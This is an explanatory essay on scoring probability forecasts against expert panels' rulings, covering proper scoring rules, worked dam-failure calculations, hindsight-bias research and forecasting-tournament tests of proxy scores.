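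Gooen asks for calibrated experts, but a calibrated panel can be biased in the theorem's sense. Suppose half of a country's dams are sound, with a 1% probability of failing, and half have seepage, with a 10% probability. The panel cannot tell from its files which are which, so it rules 5.5% every time. It is perfectly calibrated, since 5.5% of the dams fail. But an engineer who has seen the seepage and says 10% gets the same score as a colleague who overlooked it and says 1%, and both score worse than someone who says 5.5% without visiting the dam.

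To address the objection that forecasters may know better than the judges, organisers should give the judges every forecaster's notes and sources. Gooen wants judges to see all the earlier forecasts and discussion. If a calibrated panel has all the evidence that a forecaster had, she cannot predict which way its ruling will differ from her own probability. If she expected the ruling to be higher on average, she would already have grounds for raising her probability. The ruling is therefore unbiased from her position, and she does best by reporting her probability honestly. The remedy fails if she cannot convey what she knows, or if the judges read her notes and wrongly dismiss them.

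Permissivists would add that the evidence may not support any single value of θ. For them, m is only the average of what the available panels would say, and the score rewards a forecaster for matching that average.

Averaging panel members' figures can still produce a biased ruling. Witkowski and colleagues describe a coin that is equally likely to land heads 80% of the time or 20% of the time. Two people each flip it once in private, both see heads, and both correctly put the probability of heads on the next flip at 68%. Someone who knew about both flips would say about 76%. If the two had watched the same flip, 68% would be right. Panel members who read the same file are closer to the second case, so organisers can usually average their figures without adjusting the result further from 50%. They may need to make that adjustment for a panel of specialists who each know a different part of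 the case.

### Log scores and medians

The logarithmic score is the other common proper rule. A forecaster's penalty is −ln y if the event happens and −ln(1 − y) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. Against a ruling, the expected penalty is

−q ln y − (1 − q) ln(1 − y).

As with the Brier score, this equals a part that depends only on the ruling plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the ruling. Because the formula is linear in q, errors above and below the truth cancel on average, so an unbiased ruling keeps the log score proper too. Organisers can convert any proper score this way by weighting its two possible values by q and 1 − q.

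If the panel rules 8%, the log penalty is 0.378 for the engineer who said 1% and 0.281 for the one who said 10%. The 10% engineer gets the better Brier score whenever the ruling is above 5.5%, and the better log score whenever it is above about 4.0%, so the two rules rank the engineers differently at a ruling of 5%. Witkowski and colleagues give an example near the middle of the scale. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 79% gets a better Brier score than one of 60%, because it is closer, but a worse log score.

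The quadratic rule is the only strictly proper scoring rule whose expected loss depends only on the gap between the forecast and the true probability. It penalises a forecast of 1% when the true probability is 10% as much as a forecast of 51% when the true probability is 60%. The log score penalises the first error nearly nine times as much as the second. This makes it attractive for rare disasters, where a tenfold error matters more than a nine-point error in a close election. But a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the panel rules anything above 0%, even if the disaster never happens, so organisers who use log scores with rulings should set a minimum forecast.

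All of this assumes that the average ruling equals the justified probability. Rulings on small probabilities may be lopsided, because a panel can overshoot 10% by fifty points but cannot undershoot it by more than ten. Suppose the justified probability is 10% and a panel is equally likely to rule 6%, 10% or 29%. The median ruling is correct, but the average is 15%, so under the squared score a forecaster does best by reporting 15%.

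Witkowski and colleagues point out that organisers can then use a score that is proper for the median. One such score is the unsquared gap between forecast and ruling. In this example, the average gap is 7.7 points for a report of 10% and 9.3 points for a report of 15%, so the honest report of 10% scores better. The same score rewarded the dam engineer for reporting no risk when it was applied to outcomes, because the median outcome is 0 for any event that is less likely than not. Organisers who use the unsquared gap for rulings therefore can't switch to outcomes on the questions that resolve.

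If five members vote 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 30%, their average is 10% but their median is 5%. If the evidence supports 10% and votes usually fall in this pattern, taking the median makes the ruling too low and favours the wrong engineer under both the squared score and the plain gap. Organisers need to know how their judges tend to err before they choose a way to combine votes and a score to match.

### Correcting for known errors

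If organisers know how often a source is wrong, they can remove the resulting bias from forecasters' scores afterwards. *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, by Liu, Wang and Chen, starts with a source that reports only yes or no. Suppose an analyst uses poor satellite photographs to check whether remote dams have failed. She misses 20% of the failures and wrongly reports a failure at 5% of the dams that stood. If organisers treat her reports as outcomes, a forecaster who believes a dam has a 10% chance of failing should say 12.5%, which is how often the analyst will report a failure at such dams. A forecaster who believes the chance is 1% should say 5.75%.

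Let F be the forecaster's ordinary score if the dam failed and S her score if it stood. Let a be the share of failures that the analyst misses and b the share of standing dams that she reports as failures. The surrogate scores are

- [(1 − b)F − aS] / (1 − a − b) if she reports a failure;
- [(1 − a)S − bF] / (1 − a − b) if she reports that the dam stood.

A forecast of 10% has F = 0.81 and S = 0.01, so its surrogate scores are 1.023 and −0.043. If the dam really failed, the analyst reports a failure 80% of the time, and the average score is 0.8 × 1.023 + 0.2 × (−0.043) = 0.81. If it stood, the analyst reports a failure 5% of the time, and the average is 0.05 × 1.023 + 0.95 × (−0.043) = 0.01. In both cases, the forecaster's average score equals the score she would have received if the organisers had known the outcome.

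The correction adds noise, making the variance of the score in this example about 2.2 times what it would be with true outcomes. The organisers therefore need about 2.2 times as many questions for the same precision. As a + b approaches 1, the variance grows without limit, and at exactly 1 the analyst's reports carry no information about the dams. The correction also requires that, among dams with the same fate, her errors be unrelated to what the forecaster knew. It would not work properly if, for example, fog hid a valley from both of them.

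Liu and colleagues describe their rules as a special kind of proxy scoring, and organisers could apply the same idea to rulings. Suppose they tested a panel on cases with known probabilities, such as games of chance, and found that its average ruling was 2% plus half the true probability. It would average 7% when the true probability was 10%. Subtracting two points from each ruling and doubling the result would remove the bias but also double the random errors. The correction might also fail for dams, because the panel may not compress probabilities there to the same extent as in games.

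When nobody knows the error rates, Liu and colleagues estimate them from the forecasters' own reports. For each forecaster, they pick another at random, turn that person's probability into a yes or no by a weighted draw, and score the first forecaster against the draw, correcting for its estimated error rates. The method requires many similar questions and forecasters whose evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed. It also requires knowing whether most of the events are likely or unlikely, because otherwise honest reports can't be distinguished from reports that all reverse what the forecasters believe. Predicting which studies from one journal will replicate might meet these conditions. A panel whose members have all read the same file does not, because their evidence isn't independent, and neither does a one-off question, because there are no similar questions from which to estimate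 the error rates.

Proxies can also help with choices that leave one option untried. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, consider a company that must choose between two product lines after consulting experts. It will never see how the rejected line would have sold, so it cannot score forecasts about that line on outcomes. The established solution is to choose partly at random, giving every option some chance, but then the company must sometimes launch the product that everyone expects to fail. If it does so very rarely, the experts' rewards vary greatly.

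Wang and Pfeiffer have the experts forecast a private signal that the company already holds, such as an internal test result. In their simulations, the signal is positive for two-thirds of the options that would succeed and one-third of those that would not. An expert who gives an option a 70% probability of success should therefore put the probability of a positive signal at about 57%. The company scores that forecast against the signal immediately and can still choose the better option. A panel could likewise rule on two proposed dam designs, including the one that nobody builds. But the experts in these simulations were learning algorithms, and the signals had fixed error rates, which are not guaranteed for real judges of an unbuilt dam.

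### How many questions organisers need

The following example and the leakage model after it are this reference's own calculations. Two engineers forecast the chance of failure for many separate dams. The evidence about each dam supports a 10% chance of failure, and such dams do fail 10% of the time. One engineer always says 1% and the other always says 10%. To find out who is better, the organisers can score the forecasts against outcomes or against a panel's rulings.

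On each dam, the 1% engineer's score minus the 10% engineer's score is 0.18 × (q − 0.055), where q is the ruling or, under event resolution, the outcome. If q averages 10%, the average difference is 0.18 × 0.045 = 0.0081 in favour of the 10% engineer. Outcomes have a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so the standard deviation of the difference is 0.18 × 0.3 = 0.054, nearly seven times its average. Over n dams, the standard error of the average difference is 0.054/√n. It takes about 178 dams for the average difference to reach two standard errors, a common though arbitrary threshold.

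Now suppose that the panel's rulings are unbiased and have independent errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The difference in scores has a standard deviation of only 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.009, and about 5 dams are enough. In general the organisers need 4 × (variance of q) / (average of q − midpoint)² questions, where the midpoint is halfway between the two forecasts. The midpoint is the same for outcomes and unbiased rulings, so the ratio of the two numbers of questions is

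θ(1 − θ)/s²,

where s is the standard deviation of the panel's errors. Here the ratio is 0.09/0.0025 = 36.

Some risk of a wrong answer remains at these numbers. With 178 dams, the 1% engineer has the better score if nine or fewer fail, which happens a little over 1% of the time. With five bell-shaped rulings, the risk is about 2%. Under event resolution, the risk is much higher in smaller samples. With six dams or fewer, probably none will fail, and then the 1% engineer has the better score.

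In *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, an online essay, a practising forecaster reports ranking anywhere from the top 0.1% to about the 60th percentile in different sets of questions. In the best set, the writer had often given about 20% where the crowd gave 40%, and none of the dozen events happened. If twelve independent events each had exactly a 20% chance, there would be only about a 7% chance that none happened. The essay adds that someone who is rightly less confident than the crowd usually loses in a small set and gains only in the long run. Witkowski and colleagues also found, in a test on a forecasting tournament, that proxy scores did slightly better than outcomes when there were only a few questions.

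The figure of 5 depends on the panel being unbiased. The table shows what happens when the panel's average ruling is too low and its random errors are still five points.

| Average ruling (truth is 10%) | Engineer with the better average score | Dams needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5 |
| 8% | 10% | 16 |
| 7% | 10% | 45 |
| 6% | 10% | 400 |
| 5.5% | neither | no number is enough |
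| 5% | 1% | 400 |
| 3% | 1% | 16 |

If the panel's rulings average below 5.5%, they favour the wrong engineer, and more rulings make the organisers more confident in the mistake. With an average of 3%, 16 dams would be enough to reach two standard errors in the wrong direction. A panel that averages more than 6.25% still identifies the better engineer with fewer dams than it would take using outcomes. This margin for error is large because the two forecasts are far apart. If the engineers said 8% and 10%, the midpoint would be 9%, and an average error of just over one percentage point could reverse the result. Separating them would take 3,600 dams using outcomes, or 100 using unbiased rulings.

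Independence between rulings matters almost as much. A panel with a pessimistic chairman might overestimate every risk, and one with an outdated theory of seepage might underestimate them. Suppose the errors of different rulings have a correlation of 0.3, with the same overall spread of five points. All the rulings then share an error with a spread of about 2.7 points, which averaging cannot remove. About one such panel in twenty would favour the 1% engineer however many dams it considered. Several panels with different members would therefore help more than one panel considering more dams.

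We can now put numbers on Gooen's argument about tails. If a panel's typical error is half the true probability, the ratio is 36 for events with a 10% probability, about 400 at 1% and about 4,000 at 0.1%, so rulings have the greatest advantage for the rarest events. If the error instead stays at five percentage points, the ratio drops to 4 at 1% and to 0.4 at 0.1%, where outcomes would be less noisy than the panel.

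People who discussed Gooen's proposal disagreed about which assumption is realistic. One sceptic doubted that experts trained on ordinary questions could tell a 0.004% probability from a 0.008% one, and thought extreme events mostly come from causes that nobody has modelled. Gooen replied that anyone can calculate the odds of a lottery, however small, and that people can often estimate rare risks by multiplying simpler quantities. Both seem right about their own examples. A panel can rule precisely on a lottery, and perhaps on a common type of dam, but it may be wrong by a factor of ten about an unprecedented event. Rulings can also be biased, since a panel that never rules below 1% will overestimate every smaller risk.

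### When the outcome leaks into the ruling

The calculations so far treat the panel's errors as unrelated to the outcome. A panel that knows the dam failed may rule higher than it would have done otherwise. A simple model of this outcome leakage is

q = (1 − w)θ + wω,

where w is the strength of the leak. If w is 0 the panel ignores the outcome, and if w is 1 its ruling simply repeats the outcome. With θ = 10% and w = 0.3, the panel rules 37% if the dam fails and 7% if it stands.

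The score stays proper despite this. The dam fails 10% of the time, so the average ruling is 0.1 × 37% + 0.9 × 7% = 10%. In general, the average of ω is θ, so the average of q is (1 − w)θ + wθ = θ. The ruling is therefore unbiased on ordinary questions, and by the theorem a forecaster does best to report what she believes. She knows the panel will lean towards the outcome, but she can't exploit this without knowing the outcome herself.

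What grows is the variance. The leak adds w²θ(1 − θ) to the variance of the panel's other errors, s². If those errors are still five points, the two engineers' dams give these results:

| Strength of the leak (w) | Ruling if the dam fails | Ruling if it stands | Dams needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 7% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5% | 50 |

The rulings in the table exclude the random errors, but the dam counts include them. Even a panel that moves halfway to the outcome needs far fewer dams than the 178 that event resolution needs. The panel would need as many as event resolution only if the leak reached about 0.99.

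Leakage is more harmful when organisers judge a single forecast. When its strength is above 0.45, the typical ruling after a dam stands is below 5.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, so the 1% engineer wins on most of the dams. The 10% engineer still has the better average because his rare wins are much larger, and that is enough over a long contest. But an engineer whose employer judges her on one dam again faces the problem that the panel was supposed to solve.

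Leaked outcomes can even reduce a panel's bias. Suppose a panel would rule 4% on average without knowing the outcomes, which favours the worse engineer. If it moves halfway towards each outcome, and the outcomes average 10%, its average ruling becomes 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 10% = 7%, and the better engineer eventually comes out ahead. That would take about 445 dams, so organisers with such a panel would do better to score against the outcomes directly.

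These results assume that the leak is equally strong in both directions and that panels rule after both events and non-events. If the strength is w₁ when the event happens and w₀ when it does not, the average ruling differs from the true probability θ by (w₁ − w₀)θ(1 − θ). Suppose the true probability of a dam failing is 10%. A panel that moves 30% of the way to the outcome after a failure, but ignores the outcome when the dam stands, would give an average ruling of 12.7%. It would still favour a forecast of 10% over one of 1%. But if the forecasts were 10% and 14%, it would favour 14%, because 12.7% is above their midpoint of 12%.

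## Experiments on people who judge after learning the outcome

Organisers who score forecasts against a panel's rulings need to know how strongly knowledge of the outcome affects those rulings. Psychologists have studied related effects since the 1970s. In their review, *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs counted more than 800 papers on hindsight bias alone. In some experiments, people who know how a decision turned out grade the decision. In others, they estimate how probable the result was beforehand, as a panel must.

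### Grading a decision

Baron and Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short descriptions of medical decisions. In one of them, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision received an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70. Each student rated both versions of a case, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller.

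Another of their experiments used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so the judges could not suspect the decision-maker of knowing more than they did. A man who gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, he scored 15.1 when the wheel showed he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 when it showed he would have won.

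In both experiments, each person saw the same decision with different outcomes, which might have suggested that the outcome was supposed to matter. Baron and Hershey therefore showed each of 111 students in a decision-making class only one outcome. The students imagined a classmate who twice chose a deck of cards on behalf of both of them, and said whether they would let the classmate choose again. After two wins, 18 students became more willing to let the classmate choose and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 less. The other 67 did not change their answers.

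Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case in a preregistered study of 692 people recruited online. Each participant saw one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect size d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 1.10 when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. Ratings also varied more after a failure, with a standard deviation of 1.47 against 0.81.

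The two studies differ on whether people consider it a mistake to count the outcome. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, only 44 participants said the outcome should be ignored. They too rated successes higher (d = 0.64), but most participants thought outcomes were relevant and were acting on that belief. A panel may therefore need an explicit instruction to ignore the outcome, even if that is not enough. The replication used a single scenario and had no group that heard no outcome, so it can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

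Knowing the outcome also affects professionals' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, took 21 real cases in which anaesthesia had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, with identical care but a permanent injury in place of a temporary one, or the reverse. They sent the cases to 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

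People who judged the bypass case and the roulette gambles were given the probability in the question. A panel asked for the justified probability of death from the operation could have copied out 8% whatever happened to the patient. The outcome still affected how people graded the decisions. Organisers can avoid this part of the problem by asking a panel only for a probability and using the scoring rule to grade the forecaster.

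### Estimating the earlier probability

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Jerusalem and Beer Sheba 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events. One described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. A control group was not told the result and assigned probabilities totaling 100% to four possible outcomes, such as a British victory or a stalemate with a peace settlement. Four other groups read the same account, each with a different outcome presented as the true one, so three of the four had false information. These groups then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

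Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all 24, people gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Only 2.1% of those who had heard an outcome treated it as inevitable by giving it a probability of 100%.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts people thought important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students told that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those told that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Knowing the outcome could therefore affect which evidence a panel chooses, even if the panel cites that evidence carefully.

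Fischhoff then asked 80 more students to answer as they would have done if they had not known what happened. They overestimated how likely they would have thought the reported outcome was. This second experiment is closer to a ruling than the first, because Fischhoff explicitly told the students to set the outcome aside. Later researchers have mostly repeated this version.

Replications have produced conflicting results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), by Chen and colleagues, reported a clear effect among 890 people. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online catalogue of replications, gives the size of that effect as d = 0.60 and also lists two failed replications. One is *Hindsight Bias*, a preregistered Brazilian study by Seda and colleagues (2025), which found no significant difference among 431 people and an effect of only 0.12 when all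 its comparisons were pooled. The other, by Pinto (2024), has a very similar title and may not be independent of the Brazilian study. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related experiment in which people judge the results of scientific studies. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives the effect in that replication as d = 0.40 among 608 people.

Averages over many studies fall between these results. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 effects from 95 studies, 12 of them unpublished, and found a mean d of 0.39. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, give the 95% confidence interval for this mean as 0.36 to 0.42. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, reviewed 122 studies, reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35,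 and called the effect small. They also warned that "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge, can produce unusually large effects. The narrow interval around 0.39 applies to the average over many kinds of task, and the effect in any particular setting may differ from it, as the Brazilian study suggests.

A moderate shift in estimated probability can reverse a verdict when the verdict depends on a threshold. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people about a city that could pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, in case a blockage caused a flood. Under the instructions, the precaution was worthwhile if the probability of a flood was above 10%. Some participants considered the evidence at a mock planning hearing before any flood, and 24% wanted the precaution. Others considered the same evidence at a mock trial after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent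 for not taking the precaution. If participants followed the instructions, the typical estimate was below 10% in the planning group and above 10% in the trial group. Knowing the outcome may not explain the whole gap, because deciding whether to spend a city's money is a somewhat different task from deciding whether to blame the city for not spending it. The participants were also not professionals.

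Hindsight bias also depends on how the question is worded. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants recalled their earlier expectations as 7.2 points closer to the outcome than they had been. But after learning the outcome, they rated it 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than before, the opposite of hindsight bias. Someone surprised by a result may say that nobody could have foreseen it and still misremember how likely she had thought it. Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009), in *Hindsight bias redefined*, likewise found that people remained well aware in hindsight that they had been uncertain. Organisers should ask for the probability itself, since people asked whether the outcome was foreseeable may err in the other direction.

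### What reduces the effect

Telling people about the bias does little to reduce it. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes experiments in which psychologists briefed people on such biases and encouraged them to compensate, without success. It compares the biases to optical illusions, which remain compelling even when people know about them. Kamin and Rachlinski included a third group that was warned about hindsight and urged to consider other ways things might have turned out. In that group, 56% found the city negligent, nearly the same as the 57% without the warning.

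Writing down a reason for each possible outcome can reduce hindsight bias more than a warning does. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be correct before estimating the probabilities. This reduced the gap between the estimates of those who had been told the correct diagnosis and those who had not. Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to list ways an event could have ended differently. Those who had to list ten found it difficult, apparently concluded that there were few real alternatives, and showed more hindsight bias. A panel should probably write down only one or two good reasons for each outcome.

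Judges may also do better if they can see what the original forecasters were looking at. Wu and colleagues asked one group whether blurred photographs contained a person. A second group saw the sharp versions and estimated how many of the first group had answered correctly. The second group overestimated, but by less when the experimenters showed them where the first group had looked. For a ruling, the nearest equivalent is to give the panel the forecaster's notes from the time. Similarly, Aiyer and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias.

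The largest reduction in hindsight bias came from removing the statement of the outcome. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, gave 90 people, recruited mainly through psychology courses at Heidelberg University, scenarios with two possible results. In one, researchers treat a hurricane with a chemical, and it becomes either stronger or weaker. Participants who had not seen the outcome gave the actual result an average probability of 49.8%. When the outcome was printed beneath the scenario and participants were told to answer as if they did not know it, the average was 58.9%. Moments later, they read the same scenario again without the line that gave the outcome. Although they still knew what had happened, their average fell to 49.2%, so on average the bias had gone.

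Salmen and colleagues explain this by the rules of ordinary conversation. If an experimenter displays the outcome prominently, people assume that it is relevant, and telling them to ignore it draws even more attention to it. Alternatively, participants may have been trying to help. The experimenters had told everyone how foresight and hindsight estimates typically differ, so participants may have worked out which number to lower. Invented scenarios are also easier to forget about than a real disaster. Still, organisers can copy the method with almost no effort by removing the outcome from the panel's file and the wording of the question, even when every member knows the outcome.

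People's most recent judgment of a scenario seems to influence their later ones. Two weeks later, 64 of the participants returned and judged the scenarios again without the printed outcome. Their judgments averaged 54.2% for scenarios they had last judged without the outcome and 63.2% for those they had last judged with it. Someone who has spent years publicly explaining why a disaster was bound to happen is therefore a poor choice for a panel, however much she knows. Organisers might also ask members to write down their figures before discussing what happened.

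A panel that does not know the outcome cannot be influenced by it, unless it guesses correctly. This is easy to arrange at a clinicopathological conference, where a physician works through a difficult case before an audience and a pathologist then reveals the correct diagnosis. According to Collins's *Hindsight*, Dawson and colleagues (1988) interrupted eight such conferences after the presenter had listed five possible diagnoses. Half the audience wrote down a probability for each diagnosis before the pathologist spoke, and the other half did so afterwards. Forecasting organisers can also keep the panel from knowing the outcome by having it rule while the question is still open, provided they exclude any evidence that has arrived since the forecast.

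Organisers cannot withhold an event that is already common knowledge. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016), by Bernstein and colleagues, describes the trial of a group of Italian scientists and a former official after an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. In 2012 a court sentenced them to six years in prison for failing to warn the public, though an appeal court later cleared the scientists. No organiser could have found competent Italian seismologists who had not heard of the earthquake. Removing the names and dates from the file would not have helped much, because a specialist would recognise the city from its fault lines and the sequence of tremors.

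Even convening a panel can reveal the outcome. Baron and Hershey note that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. A panel that receives one anonymous dam survey can reasonably guess that the dam failed. If the organisers mix it with twenty surveys of dams that stood, the panel learns much less from being asked. This may be enough for lesser-known events, and organisers could also recruit experts from another country or a neighbouring field. For a war or a pandemic, they must either collect rulings before the outcome or accept that the panel will have some information about it and try to measure how much.

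### Accountability for reasoning or results

How organisers score forecasters may also affect the quality of their forecasts. Psychologists have compared process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a judgment, with outcome accountability, in which they answer for whether it proved right. Early laboratory results favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, found that it improved probability judgments in some respects, whereas outcome accountability only made them worse. A plausible reason is that people held responsible for a result, without guidance on how to improve it, become anxious and inconsistent.

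A much longer experiment supported holding people accountable for outcomes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov, Patil, Mellers and Tetlock (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for the quality of their reasoning, for their accuracy, for both or for neither. All three accountable groups forecast more accurately than the fourth. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew during the tournament.

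Forecasters under process accountability, who had to answer for their reasoning, shared more useful knowledge, and other people who read what they wrote became more accurate. Forecasters in the hybrid condition were more accurate than those under process accountability alone and shared knowledge better than those under outcome accountability alone.

This is good evidence against judging forecasters only on their explanations when outcomes arrive within months. It is weaker evidence against rulings, because nobody in the tournament received a score against a panel's estimate of the justified probability. Under rulings, the panel assesses the forecaster's number, not the explanation, so a forecaster who argues well for 40% still does badly if the panel rules 10%. The growing gap also suggests that the outcome-accountable forecasters were learning from results. On a question that resolves in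 thirty years, they would have no results to learn from in the meantime, but a panel could tell them within weeks that their figure was too high. None of these experiments tested whether that kind of feedback improves forecasters or only teaches them to imitate the panel.

For questions that resolve quickly, the hybrid result supports rewarding both accuracy and reasoning, and publishing the explanations so that others can use them.

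### How far a ruling is likely to move

Fischhoff's figures give a rough estimate of the leak, which ranges in the earlier model from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the ruling repeats the outcome). His control groups divided 100% among four outcomes, so their average estimate was 25%. Hearing that an outcome had happened raised the estimate of its probability by an average of 10.8 points out of a possible 75, a leak of about 0.14. In the Heidelberg study, the printed outcome moved the average by 9 points out of a possible 50, a leak of 0.18.

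That 9-point shift equals a d of 0.36. If answers in the other studies had a similar spread and started near 50%, the leak would be about 0.2 for Guilbault and colleagues' average d of 0.39, about 0.3 for the successful replication of Fischhoff, and about 0.06 for the Brazilian one.

Suppose a panel has a leak of 0.15, and the evidence supported a 10% chance that a dam would fail. The panel would rule 23.5% if the dam failed and 8.5% if it stood. After a failure, an engineer who had correctly said 10% would get a squared error of 0.018, while an alarmist who had said 20% would get a better score of 0.001. The leak does less damage over many dams. In the earlier comparison of forecasts of 1% and 10%, a leak of 0.15 would raise the number of dams needed only from 5 to about 9.

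The leak may also be larger when an event happened than when it did not. In Fischhoff's published results, the control groups gave four of the outcomes less than 15%, with an average of 11%. People told that one of these outcomes had happened gave it 24% on average. People told that something else had happened gave it 12%, so their estimate was no lower than the control groups'. Each of these groups had only about twenty people, but Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's review also found a stronger effect for events that happened than for events that did not. With a leak of 0.15 after failures and none after survivals, rulings on dams whose evidence supported a 10% chance of failure would average about 11.4%.

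Some of the shift may be legitimate, as Hedden argues. Fischhoff accepted that people might be learning from the outcome, and pointed out that nobody can be certain what probability was justified for a unique war. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments in which hindsight bias accompanied better estimates of new cases in the same field. But a leak of 0.15 seems too large for some judges. The judge who was unsure whether a survey supported 1% or 10% should have moved from 5.5% to 9.2% after the dam failed, but a leak of 0.15 would move her to about 20%.

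These experiments provide very little evidence about rare events. The lowest judged probability in Fischhoff's printed results was 6.3%, which rose to 12.3% when people learned the outcome had happened. He calculated that news of an outcome roughly doubled its odds on average, and more than doubled them for unlikely outcomes. If an event's justified probability was 1%, a panel that doubled the odds would put it at about 2%, while a panel that moved 15% of the way to certainty would put it at about 16%. Both rules fit the results for moderate probabilities reasonably well, but their estimates differ by a factor of eight at 1%.

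The vignette results are also hard to extend to a panel of experts with a thick file. Fischhoff's students spent 20 to 30 minutes on a questionnaire about a 150-word story that left a great deal open. Failure records for hundreds of similar dams would leave much less room for the outcome to shift a panel's estimate. A long file without such records might leave more room than the story did, since it contains more facts that can look important afterwards. Experts know better than students which warning signs turn out to be false alarms, but the outcome still changed the anaesthetists' ratings a good deal in Caplan's study.

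Deliberation could make a group's judgments better or worse. One member may remind the others of a warning after which nothing happened, or a confident colleague may persuade them all that the collapse was obvious. Adding members would not remove the influence of knowing the outcome, because they all know it. The participants in these experiments mostly worked alone, so their results cannot show which effect is stronger.

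To measure how much knowing the outcome changes the rulings of panels like their own, organisers could take dams whose fate is not widely known, give identical files to several panels, and tell only half of the panels what happened. They could then compare the two sets of rulings, separately for dams that failed and dams that stood. The comparison would not show whether the uninformed panels were right, which requires cases where someone knows the probability independently.

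## Tournaments that scored forecasts against other people's judgments

Nobody knows the true probability of an election result or a war, so organisers can rarely check a panel's estimates directly. But they can check whether scores based on other people's judgments identify the same good forecasters as scores based on outcomes, and whether people forecast as carefully when those judgments decide their scores. Most tests so far have used judgments that other forecasters made at about the same time as the forecasts, before anyone knew the outcomes.

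### Choosing the better of two forecasters

Witkowski and colleagues, who proved that a squared score against an unbiased proxy is proper, also tested a proxy on data from the Good Judgment Project. The project gave the US intelligence community probabilities for geopolitical events, such as Angela Merkel winning the next election for German chancellor. The researchers used data from its third year, 2013–14, when participants chose which questions to answer. They averaged each person's forecasts from the first seven days of a question, which left 426 forecasters and 98 questions.

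Their proxy was the crowd's average forecast, pushed away from 50%. If the average is m, the proxy is

m² / (m² + (1 − m)²).

With an exponent of 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%, and an average of 10% becomes 1.2%. A crowd's average often needs to be moved further from 50% because its members hold different pieces of information, like the two people who flip the same coin in private. That exponent had worked best in the project's earlier years.

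The researchers found 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they drew 30 questions at random, scored both people on the outcomes and recorded the winner. They then drew up to 30 more questions and picked a winner twice, once using the outcomes and once using the proxy. With 30 questions, their pick matched the recorded winner 65% of the time using the proxy and 71% of the time using the outcomes.

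The recorded winner is not always the better forecaster, because 30 outcomes involve a good deal of luck. Suppose 30 outcomes identify the better forecaster with probability c. Two separate sets of 30 agree when both are right or both are wrong. They agree 71% of the time, so c² + (1 − c)² = 0.71, and c is about 82%. If the proxy is right with probability s, it agrees with the recorded winner with probability 0.82s + 0.18(1 − s). That agreement is 65%, so s is about 73%. Witkowski and colleagues describe this as around 89% of what outcomes achieve. But a coin toss would be right half the time, and the proxy improves on that by 23 points while outcomes improve on it by 32, so the proxy achieves about 72% of the improvement.

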